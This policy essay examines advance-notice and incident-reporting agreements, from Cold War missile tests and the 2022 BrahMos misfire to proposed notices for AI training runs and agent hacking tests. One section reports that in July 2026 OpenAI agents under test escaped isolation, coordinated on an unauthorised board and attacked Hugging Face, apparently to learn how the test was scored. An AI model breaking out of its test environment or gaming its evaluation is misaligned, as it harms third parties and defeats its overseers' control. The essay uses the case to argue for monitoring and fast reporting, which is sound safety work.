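When a message gets lost inside the recipient's government, the crew is in the same position as if the rival had never sent it. In the earlier illustration, the rival announced 98% of its tests, and about one in 223 unannounced launches was an attack. Suppose the recipient's own offices then lose 2% of the messages. The crew now has notice of only about 96% of tests, so the number of unexplained tests roughly doubles, and only about one in 440 launches without a notice is an attack. A missing notice is now about half as strong a sign of an attack, although the sender's behavior hasn't changed.

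A former CIA official seems to have exaggerated in calling the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Several sources cited by Russia Matters, including the diplomat who described the briefcase, say that officials in Moscow quickly saw the mistake and stood down. Relations were also fairly good in 1995, and nobody in Moscow had an obvious reason to expect an American attack.

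### Able Archer, 1983

NATO's Able Archer exercise came at a much worse time. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and new American missiles were due to arrive in Europe before the end of the year. Able Archer 83 was a command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons without firing any. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, describes the script. Soviet troops cross into West Germany on 4 November with the help of chemical weapons, NATO replies in kind, and then it uses nuclear weapons. Staff played this out from 7 to 11 November. (Some accounts have the exercise starting on 2 November, a date that Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) disputes on the basis of an American after-action report.)

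The story that this nearly caused a war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that American forces might have begun a countdown to nuclear war, but nobody has found such a telegram in the archives.

Other evidence of alarm doesn't depend on him. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe that November, wrote in a January 1989 memo that the Soviet 4th Air Army had issued an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising American readiness in response, and later wondered what might have happened if the Americans had raised it. The State Department printed his memo in an official history in 2021 but has since quietly removed it, along with the rest of a 15-page appendix. The National Security Archive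 (2025), a research group that campaigns for the release of government records, has republished the pages. They include the reply of two senior CIA staff members, who called the Soviet alert "worrisome" and "abnormally high".

Perroots's memo prompted an investigation by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House from outside the intelligence agencies. After more than 75 interviews, the board concluded in 1990 that some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike. It also judged that the exercise might have unintentionally put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The report became public in 2015, after what the National Security Archive (2015) calls a 12-year fight.

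NATO had also substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British report of March 1984. In earlier years the exercise began with forces already at general alert. In 1983 NATO added messages simulating the move from normal readiness to general alert, which a listener would expect to hear before a real attack. A confidential Soviet General Staff article of February 1984 complained that NATO's exercises the year before had been hard to tell apart from preparations for large-scale aggression.

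Miles thinks the danger is a myth. He relies heavily on East German and Czechoslovak records and on interviews with former Soviet officials, and his main points are these:

- East German officers knew the script in advance, and noted that the nuclear part served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation.
- The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting after the airliner was lost. Its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters.
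- RYaN, the KGB project for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was still a research effort. Officials did not settle its list of 292 warning signs until 1986.
- The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the script reached the use of nuclear weapons. Commanders who expected the exercise to conceal an attack would hardly have relaxed then.

Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny have also argued that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. Their evidence is incomplete, because the KGB's archives remain closed and retired generals may not want to admit that they panicked. But Miles's argument about the Politburo is convincing.

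Miles is less convincing about the overall danger, because Perroots's worry didn't depend on the Politburo expecting an attack. Miles accepts that some Soviet units raised their readiness, and explains this as a routine response to a big exercise and a precaution for the national holiday on 7 November. Even so, an American commander who saw aircraft preparing for nuclear use could have raised his own alert, and his Soviet counterpart could have responded. Perroots's restraint stopped that sequence at the first step, though he had no message from Moscow to help him.

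The 1975 Helsinki notice rules did not cover Able Archer because they were based on the number of troops in the field, and the exercise consisted mostly of staff officers and radio messages. A notice would have given the most senior Soviet officials little new information, since East Germany had a spy at NATO headquarters and Soviet officers listened to the hourly signal on NATO's nuclear communications network. A notice might have helped at lower levels if it had reached the air force staffs and explained that the message formats were new and the rising alert levels were simulated. A matching Soviet notice about the holiday alert would have helped Perroots.

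A CIA memo of March 1984 records that some American officials wanted to warn Moscow about future nuclear exercises. The 1989 agreement on strategic exercises required advance notice of some of them, but it would not have covered a headquarters drill like Able Archer.

Advance notice would not have helped with another alarm that autumn, because there was no launch to announce. On 26 September Soviet satellites falsely reported a mass launch of American missiles, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the report. If the false signal had shown a single missile, a reliable notice system would have made it more alarming, because the crew would have found no notice to match it.

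### The BrahMos accident, 2022

At 18:43 local time on 9 March 2022, Pakistani radar picked up a fast object over India. It was an unarmed Indian BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. It crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50, after flying 124 km through Pakistani airspace. It damaged some property and hurt no one, though several airliners were flying close to its path. These times are Pakistan's, as collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*.

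India had hotlines to Pakistan, including one dating from 1971 between the two armies' directors of military operations, but did not use them, according to Pakistani officials. India said nothing in public until 11 March, when it called the accident "deeply regrettable" and blamed a technical malfunction, as reported in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Meanwhile, Pakistan grounded all military and civilian aircraft for nearly six hours and reportedly kept front-line bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March, but it did not fire back.

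India's account then changed from a malfunction to human error. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure, according to Kadidal (2022). *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (Ul Hassan, 2024) reports that in 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had stayed attached to a junction box while a convoy carried it. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that a government lawyer told the same court the misfire could have led to war.

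Nobody had planned the launch, so advance notice was impossible. The failure was in reporting it afterwards, which the existing agreements did not clearly require. The 2005 agreement on missile tests excludes cruise missiles. A 2007 agreement covers accidents related to nuclear weapons, but American air force intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. A better rule would cover any missile that crosses the border, set a deadline in minutes, and let a duty officer send the message without waiting for a minister. The missile was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes, so even then the message might not have reached Pakistan's air defences in time, but it could have shortened an alert that lasted nearly five days.

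A prompt report would also have been easier to believe. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, rules out an accident and thinks India most likely fired the missile on purpose. The evidence of a badly handled convoy suggests it was an accident, but India allowed the suspicion to grow by staying silent for two days and then changing its story. CASS, another Pakistani think tank, accepts that accidents happen and asks India to use the existing channels quickly when they do. It also wants real target coordinates removed from missiles before inspections and training.

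According to CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, both governments projected calm after the accident. That was easier in March 2022 than it would have been in February 2019, when Indian and Pakistani aircraft were bombing each other's territory. Good timing therefore helped keep the situation calm, which a message should have done.

### Do these measures need good relations first?

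Sceptics see confidence-building measures as a symptom of good relations. They argue that governments sign them when tension is already falling and drop them when it rises, so the agreement and the calm have the same cause. Marie-France Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) made a related argument, warning that supporters had oversold the measures and that the states that most need an agreement find it hardest to reach one.

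The history of launch notices gives the sceptics considerable support. Reagan's 1982 proposal made no progress until relations began to improve in 1985. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan set up hotlines, but the two governments often ignored or suspended them in crises, according to Alberque and colleagues. NATO and Russia built a system for sharing live pictures of air traffic, declared it ready for use in 2011, and abandoned it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia also ignored Ukraine's formal questions during the military build-up of 2021–22.

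The usual reply is that the 1988 launch agreement has outlived nearly all other arms control between Washington and Moscow. India and Pakistan have also exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several crises in which their forces fought each other. These agreements suggest that governments may need relations to improve before they sign a notice agreement, but can keep to it when relations are very bad. Proposing one only once a crisis has begun is therefore probably too late.

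An agreement can last without making conflict less likely, and the more rigorous research on agreements is only partly reassuring. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Page Fortna examined how long peace lasted after ceasefires between states. Stronger agreements went with longer peace even after she controlled for circumstances that affect the chance of renewed war, such as how decisive the victory was and how costly the fighting had been. This counts against the view that agreements merely reflect good relations. But the measures she singled out were demilitarised zones, guarantees by outside powers, peacekeeping, and joint commissions for settling disputes, all of which require more of governments than advance notice does. The naval reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement somewhat resemble a joint commission, but counts of incidents at sea are too unreliable to show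 what the reviews achieved.

### Do narrow duties last longer?

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. Their examples mostly fit, but the wider record includes modest agreements that failed and broad ones that lasted.

| Arrangement | What it asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area | Still in use |
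| India–Pakistan list of nuclear sites, 1988 | One exchange a year | Annual since 1992 |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Answering calls | Many failed attempts |
| START I, 1991 | Launch notices, missile telemetry, inspections | Ran its full term to 2009 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | Shared warning data and a joint staff in Moscow | Never opened |
| NATO–Russia airspace system | A continuous shared air picture | Ready in 2011, abandoned in 2014 |
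| Hague Code, 2002 | Launch notices without a deadline, from many states | In force, with patchy compliance |

A notice system seems more likely to survive if its duty can run on its own, through an office that already exists, than if its duty is narrow. The telephone link could hardly be narrower, but it works badly because Chinese officers need political approval before they can speak. START I was broad and very intrusive, yet it ran for its full term because both sides wanted the limits it verified, and its notices ended when it expired. The systems that failed also depended on something the governments were fighting about, missile defence in one case and the whole relationship after Crimea in the other.

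Drawing lessons from surviving agreements is also difficult because states choose what they sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly keep their treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. The exemptions in the Russia–China and India–Pakistan agreements suggest that this is true of launch notices.

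A duty to give notice can be worth having even if governments give up little by keeping it, since a single message may one day prevent a disastrous mistake. But the good record of such duties doesn't show that governments would keep a more demanding one, such as a duty to reveal a new weapon's first test. The 1988 agreement is a limited precedent for demanding duties because the Soviet Union and the United States could already see each other's launches, so they gave up very little by signing it.

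Alberque and colleagues also say that success depends less on technical design than on political willingness. That fits the 2022 case, in which India had a hotline and did not use it. But in 1995 Norway was willing and sent the message, and the failure was in how the message was relayed.

### A checklist for a new activity

The cases suggest some questions to ask before drafting a duty of notice for any activity, military or not.

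1. Could a rival mistake the activity for an attack, or for preparation for one? If not, notice will mostly produce paperwork.
2. Can the rival see the activity for itself? If it can't, it has no way to check a notice or to spot a missing one.
3. Do both governments fear a mistake more than they value keeping the other side guessing?
4. Does the duty cover the form of the activity that causes the most alarm? Able Archer had too few troops to count, and the BrahMos was the wrong kind of missile.
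5. Does the notice say what has changed since last time, such as a bigger rocket or a new message format?
6. Do the people watching the screens receive the notice, and do they confirm it?
7. When something unplanned happens, who may explain it to the other side, how soon, and without whose permission?
8. Would the duty survive the collapse of any larger agreement that the governments negotiated alongside it?

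## Choosing which AI activities to announce, when and in what detail

AI activities don't show up on radar as missile launches do, so the drafters of a notice agreement would first have to work out which ones could harm a rival or be misread by one. Harm is easier to picture than misreading. Software that one country is testing might break into another country's computers, and the victim would see an intrusion coming from its rival's machines.

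With AI, the misreading is less direct. A training run injures nobody, but a rival that learns of one may conclude that the other side is about to pull far ahead, and act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists what such a rival might do, from spying on a developer's staff to stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), secretly degrading a training run or, at the extreme, attacking many data centres at once. The paper urges AI powers to make these steps clear to each other in advance, and notes that coordination could keep a state from wrecking a data centre that only runs consumer services.

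A useful notice therefore helps the recipient tell a harmless event from the one it fears. Five AI activities are plausible candidates for notice, and they do well or badly on this test for different reasons.

### Five candidate activities

In an initial training run, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The run lasts weeks or months, and the developer has to book the chips and power long beforehand, so it is the easiest of the five to announce. A rival would learn from the notice when a new model is coming but not much about what it will do, which the developer may not know either. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that new capabilities are often discovered only after training, when testers look for them.

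In a reinforcement-learning run, developers set an existing model tasks and strengthen whatever behaviour earns a reward. They use this method to teach models long practical jobs such as writing software, and it can also teach them to find security holes. These runs are harder to announce than initial training because a developer may start, stop and restart many of them on one model. A duty that covered only initial training would miss them all.

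A rival may worry most about a developer using its model to speed up its own research, because that could turn a small lead into a large one. But this use spreads from one team to another, so there is no start date to announce. Regular reports would suit it better, just as European armies exchange annual calendars as well as notices of single exercises. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which the United States and China would share the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on the capabilities of models they use internally.

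Nobody is likely to mistake the public release of an AI model for an attack, and rival states hear about it on the same day as everyone else. The danger is that hackers get a better tool before defenders have repaired their systems. That justifies early notice when the developer's tests have found a dangerous skill, but not for every new model.

The last candidate is testing whether AI agents can break into computer networks. Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If agents get out of the test environment and into someone else's network, its owner sees a real break-in. These tests are the closest AI equivalent to a missile test because they are short and scheduled, and they may look exactly like an attack.

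| Activity | What worries a rival | Clear start? | Suggested duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training run | A sudden lead | Yes | Notice 30 days ahead, above a compute threshold |
| Large reinforcement-learning run | New skills in a model the rival thought it knew | Sometimes | The same notice, with earlier training added to the total |
| Use in the developer's own research | A lead that keeps growing | No | A report twice a year |
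| Public release | Better tools for hackers | Yes | Notice only if tests found a dangerous skill |
| Tests of agents that can attack networks | A break-in that looks deliberate | Yes | A hazard warning, and a fast report if agents get out |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR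 thought the agents attacked mainly to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face in July, as a navy warns ships away from a danger area before live firing, because it did not expect its agents to leave the test environment. The break-in was more like the Indian missile that flew into Pakistan by accident in 2022.

A vaguer warning might have done some good. OpenAI could have told a list of security teams that it would be testing agents able to attack networks from 10 to 15 July, and given them its machines' internet addresses and a telephone number. Hugging Face's staff would then have had a suspect and someone to call. Nine days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding, and a call might have shortened that by several days. But this would have depended on the traffic coming from the listed addresses, and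 agents that have escaped may go through other people's machines.

If developers test such agents every week, security teams will soon stop reading the warnings. A government could also announce a test as an alibi for a real intrusion. The recipient should therefore telephone when a warning arrives, and never let the traffic through because of it.

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States, so the break-in needed no diplomacy. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have had to judge what the intrusion was during the same nine days. A fast report after the event would have mattered far more than a warning before it, and OpenAI could have sent that report only after working out what its agents had done. The most useful rule might govern conduct, such as a ban on running these tests on machines with any route to the open internet, combined with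 a duty to monitor the agents closely enough to notice an escape within hours. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, so a promise of isolation alone would not have been enough.

An agreement would also have to define an incident, which the workshop that Shoker and colleagues describe left open. They suggested a possible distinction between a model showing a new and dangerous capability and people misusing a model on a large scale. The Hugging Face case fits neither description well, because no one misused the agents and the skill was what OpenAI was testing. A drafter could cover it by defining an incident by its effect, for example as any unauthorised entry by an AI system into a computer outside the test.

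### What others have proposed

Writers on AI have mostly treated advance notice as an example from history. Shoker and colleagues' report on the 2023 workshop, which OpenAI held with the University of California, Berkeley, is typical. It mentions observers at military exercises and exchanges of data on troop movements. Its list of measures for AI includes hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, watermarks and joint testing, but not advance notice.

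*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas's 2024 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes many notices used in other fields, including those for spacecraft launches and for manoeuvres that might endanger other satellites. Her ten suggestions for AI cover such things as national strategies, legal reviews of weapons and talks between armed forces, but not notice. Drafters can still use a test that she takes from a 2013 report by United Nations experts on outer space. Under this test, they specify who should carry out a measure, what exactly they should do, and why, when and how, and then specify the same details for whoever confirms that it was done.

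In 2021, CNAS proposed notice between states for a different activity, the deployment of drones and other machines that act without a human at the controls. Its "international autonomous incidents agreement" would apply the ideas of the 1972 naval agreement to these machines. Governments could share information about plans to deploy them in disputed areas, and their armed forces could consult each other about what the machines did there. CNAS noted that other countries can watch how a drone behaves even though they can't inspect its code. They can't watch a model in training this way.

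The clearest example for training runs is a hypothetical agreement in Daley (2026), *Proving the Negative*. The United States and China would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and ban any such run that was undeclared or unmonitored. Daley uses the agreement as a demanding case for thinking about verification, not as a plan to implement, because a real system would also need the countries that host chips and cloud services. He considers warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability but still useful, because both sides can keep developing AI with less fear of surprise.

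Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed much more than advance notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Under a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, each state would report a run in the middle band to an international agency before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the state could go ahead, although the agency could extend that period. Despite the report and the waiting period, this is a licensing system with a ban on larger runs. The agency would share the reports with other states only if it found a violation, so the reports would not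 directly reassure a rival.

Some proposals would supply the information that a notice system needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require companies to tell their own government about planned frontier training runs, and the government could later require prior approval. It doesn't propose notifying rival countries, but a government would need this information before it could announce a run. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends confidence-building measures among the leading AI countries to make military AI research more transparent, but doesn't single out advance notice.

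Other proposals concern messages sent after an incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the two governments should have a light but formal way to notify each other. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a dialogue that would also review each incident, with a structure borrowed from the two countries' 1998 maritime agreement. That agreement is an awkward model for responding quickly, as the long wait for a meeting after the 2001 collision off Hainan showed.

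After their September 2026 summit, the US and China both announced a channel for incidents and further talks, which Washington calls a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and Beijing a dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would give rapid warning of serious incidents and the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government has described the channel as a way to announce planned runs or tests.

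MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange technical best practices without negotiating an arms control-style agreement. They would probably see a duty to announce training runs as the start of such an agreement.

### Working out a compute threshold

Any duty that covers training needs a threshold. The following figures are an illustration, not a description of any real developer's plans. Take a cluster of 200,000 H100s, a Nvidia chip that AI data centres use in large numbers. Each can perform up to 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose the run achieves 35% of that in practice, because chips wait for data, wait for each other and sometimes fail. The cluster then performs

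200,000 × 990 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.35 ≈ 6.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a second,

or about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> a day. The table shows how long it would take to reach various totals, and how long a cluster five times as large would take.

| Total computation | 200,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 17 days | 3 days |
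| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 84 days | 17 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 167 days | 33 days |

Lead time has to be counted back from the start of training. If a drafter set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, copied the 24 hours from the 1988 missile agreement, and counted back from the moment the run crosses the threshold, the notice for a run on the smaller cluster would arrive when the run was already 94% complete. A rival would then have one day to ask questions.

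The recipient of a notice can ask questions until the model exists, so its useful warning is the lead time plus the length of the run. With 30 days' notice before the start, it has about 47 days for a 10<sup>26</sup> run on the smaller cluster and 33 on the larger one. For a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, it has about 114 and 47 days. As clusters grow, runs get shorter and the lead time makes up most of the warning. An agreement that relied on the length of the run would give less warning every year, even if everyone complied.

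Thirty days' notice seems manageable because a large run needs months of preparation. A much longer notice period would lead to many corrections, since developers change the size and date of a run late in planning. The run could start at any time within a 14-day window, and if it didn't, the sender would need to issue a new notice. Developers also extend runs that are going well, so a run that starts below the threshold may end above it. In that case, the developer should report the extension within 24 hours of deciding on it.

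The text also needs to say how to count operations in each number format, because otherwise two honest governments could disagree about whether a run crossed the threshold. The 990 trillion figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, and the same chip performs about twice as many operations a second in the less precise 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues use 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation in their cost estimates. On those assumptions, the cluster of 200,000 would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about six days instead of 17.

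The threshold depends on how many notices the recipient can read. The cluster would reach the lower threshold that Scher and colleagues propose, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, in under three minutes. Sixteen H100s, the largest group they would allow outside monitored buildings, would need three weeks. A threshold that low makes sense for stopping dangerous training everywhere, but a foreign ministry that received a notice for every run of that size would be reading about university projects. At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which California's law on frontier AI already uses, only a few very well-funded developers would have anything to announce. A developer might also split one run into several smaller ones to stay below the threshold, as armies have split exercises. Daley lists how to count distributed runs among the questions that negotiators would fight over. The simplest answer is to add up all the computation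 that went into a model, including that of any earlier model it builds on.

### Why compute is a weakening guide, and how to revise it

A threshold in FLOP is useful only as long as the amount of computation indicates what the model can do. That link is weakening because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continued for two years, a result that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which the illustrative cluster could perform in about two days.

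Some strong models already fall well below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, and describe models like these as near the frontier. The cluster could train either in less than a day, and neither developer would have had to announce the training run. Even among the largest models, more training computation doesn't always mean a stronger model. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, an older and weaker model, although it expected the next generation to be larger again.

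Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because a rule that counts only the initial run can miss much of the training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used its 200,000-chip cluster to run reinforcement learning on the same scale as initial training. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website limits training that builds on an existing model to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a tenth of its main limit. For a notice agreement, it may be enough to add the two kinds of training together, as long as the notice specifies which one is about to start.

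A training threshold cannot capture what happens once a model is running. Developers can give a model more computation to think through each problem, which Daley notes can add new capabilities without a new training run. The software around the model also affects its performance. In September 2026 ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Any notice of the training run would have been the same in both cases.

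*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts most of this. It expects much of the danger to come from later training and from the use of finished models, and dangerous runs to need less and less computation. It still focuses on large runs because rivals who don't trust each other could more easily agree on a limit they can count. That focus seems right for notice too, where a poor measure does less harm than in a ban. A badly placed threshold in a ban either stops harmless work or lets dangerous work through, while in a notice agreement it leads to unnecessary notices or missed chances to talk.

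Even so, a drafter should expect to revise the threshold and make revision easy. The European rules on military exercises are hard to change because a single government can block any revision. Puscas reports that biologists worry that scientific advances are making the forms states fill in under the Biological Weapons Convention outdated. The draft treaty lets a technical secretariat change the thresholds, but two rivals are unlikely to give that power to anyone else.

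If the threshold fell by default, there would be no need for a third party. The agreement could halve it every January unless both governments agreed to leave it alone. A government that wanted to keep the threshold where it was would have to persuade the other. Under the European rules, the party that wants change must do the persuading. The number of notices would grow, with more coming from smaller companies that have less practice at writing them. If the threshold fell too fast, both governments would have a reason to agree on a pause.

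A second trigger could catch models that the compute threshold misses. The agreement could require notice before a model is deployed, even internally, whenever the developer's own tests show that it has passed a danger level the developer has published. Large developers in California already have to publish such levels. They choose the levels themselves, so a company could set them high to avoid giving notice. But a company that has told its customers and regulators that a skill is dangerous will find it awkward to decide otherwise when its model has that skill.

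### A specimen notice

In the hypothetical notice below, the United States tells China that an American developer plans a large reinforcement-learning run on a model it has already trained. The last column marks each field as useful to the recipient, harmless, or commercially sensitive.

| Field | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 2027-004 | Harmless |
| From and to | Notification office, Washington, to its counterpart in Beijing | Harmless |
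| Time of sending | 2 February 2027, 15:00 GMT | Useful |
| Activity | Reinforcement-learning run on an existing model | Useful |
| Start | Between 4 and 17 March 2027; not valid after 17 March | Useful |
| Expected end | Before 31 July 2027 | Useful |
| Total computation, including earlier training | Between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Useful as a range; the exact figure is commercially sensitive |
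| What is new since the last notice | The developer's first run to train agents on breaking into networks | Useful |
| Connection to outside networks | None | Useful |
| Stated purpose | General commercial model | Harmless |
| Contact for questions | Duty officer, staffed around the clock | Useful |
| Developer's name | Not sent | Commercially sensitive |
| Data centre | Not sent | Commercially sensitive, and a security risk |
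| Training code, data and methods | Not sent | Commercially sensitive |

Together, the range for total computation and the loose end date make it hard to work out how much computing power the developer is using. If the notice gave a total of exactly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and dates 17 days apart, anyone could divide one by the other and learn that the developer was running the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s at 35% of their peak speed, which would be valuable to a competitor. With a tenfold range and an end date months away, a government would still have enough information to ask a question, but a competitor would learn very little.

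I marked the stated purpose as harmless because every sender would write the same thing and no recipient could rely on it. The line about what is new is far more useful, because Chinese network defenders can learn from it what kind of skill the new model is likely to have. Developers will resist including it for the same reason.

Leaving the data centre's location out of a notice makes it harder for the recipient to check the notice against satellite pictures. *The Closing Window* proposes that governments share such locations anyway. But if states are considering sabotaging each other's training runs, a notice with a date and an address would help a saboteur plan an attack. A standing list of sites, sent separately and without dates, would be safer than naming one site in each notice.

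Governments should send these notices, because the duty is between states and a company can't commit its country. The developer would file a full version with its own government, perhaps 45 days ahead, and officials would remove the sensitive fields and send the rest by the 30-day deadline. The United States could use its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center for this. China has no equivalent center for communicating with the United States, although the planned incident channel will need someone to answer it. The United States would also need a new domestic rule requiring developers to file. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as requiring safety frameworks and reports of dangerous incidents, but these wouldn't give federal officials advance notice of a training run.

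Hazard warnings about agent tests should go directly to the people who need them, much as warnings to ships reach captains without passing through a foreign ministry. Many countries have computer emergency response teams that handle attacks on networks. A few days before a test, a developer could send these teams the test dates, its own internet addresses and a telephone number, with a copy to its government. If the agents escaped the test environment, the developer would report this to the same recipients within hours, without waiting for a minister's approval.

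## Checking an AI notice without exposing secrets

Satellites and radar detect a missile launch whether or not anyone has announced it, but outsiders have much less evidence of an AI training run. A data centre draws power and gives off heat whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### What outsiders can see in 2026

Buildings are the easiest part to check, because satellite images show the construction of data centres, chip factories and power plants. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, analysts probably can't tell an AI data centre from any other kind in these images, and might mistake a data centre for another type of industrial building unless they recognise the cooling equipment. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips.

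Analysts can learn more from power consumption. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), energy monitoring can reveal large clusters, and analysts can convert the consumption into a rough FLOP figure. The illustrative cluster of 200,000 H100 chips from the previous section would need about 280 megawatts if each chip draws up to 700 watts and servers and cooling double that. An analyst who learned that figure could estimate the number of chips and arrive at about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day. But this is an estimate of what the site could compute, and it would be far too low if the chips were newer and more efficient.

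Chip supply is also fairly visible, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has bought, but smuggling makes the estimate less reliable. Millions of chips had also left the factories before anyone proposed tracking them.

None of this shows which model a developer is training, what it is for or how well it turned out. Spies may learn some of that, and a powerful model that many people use will eventually have visible effects on the economy. Even then, the use of AI for AI research and cyber operations may stay hidden, and a rival probably fears those uses most.

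### Why states refuse the access that would prove compliance

A state could remove the doubt by letting its rival look inside. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain arms races, because a state can prove it isn't cheating by giving the other side enough access. They say states seldom do this because an inspector looking for banned weapons also learns other things, such as how best to attack the base.

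In one model, a state that might arm bargains with a rival that monitors it. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must make detection likely enough that cheating isn't worth trying. Under the security requirement, it must not give the monitor so much military advantage that the monitor would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. No deal is possible if the monitor needs more access than the other state can safely allow.

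Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several arms races. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit the building of large warships, which they could count by espionage, but not land or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Most Cold War agreements, including those that required notice of missile launches, also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

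Checking a notice without exposing secrets is harder for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

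| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: several ways to check, with little exposed | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

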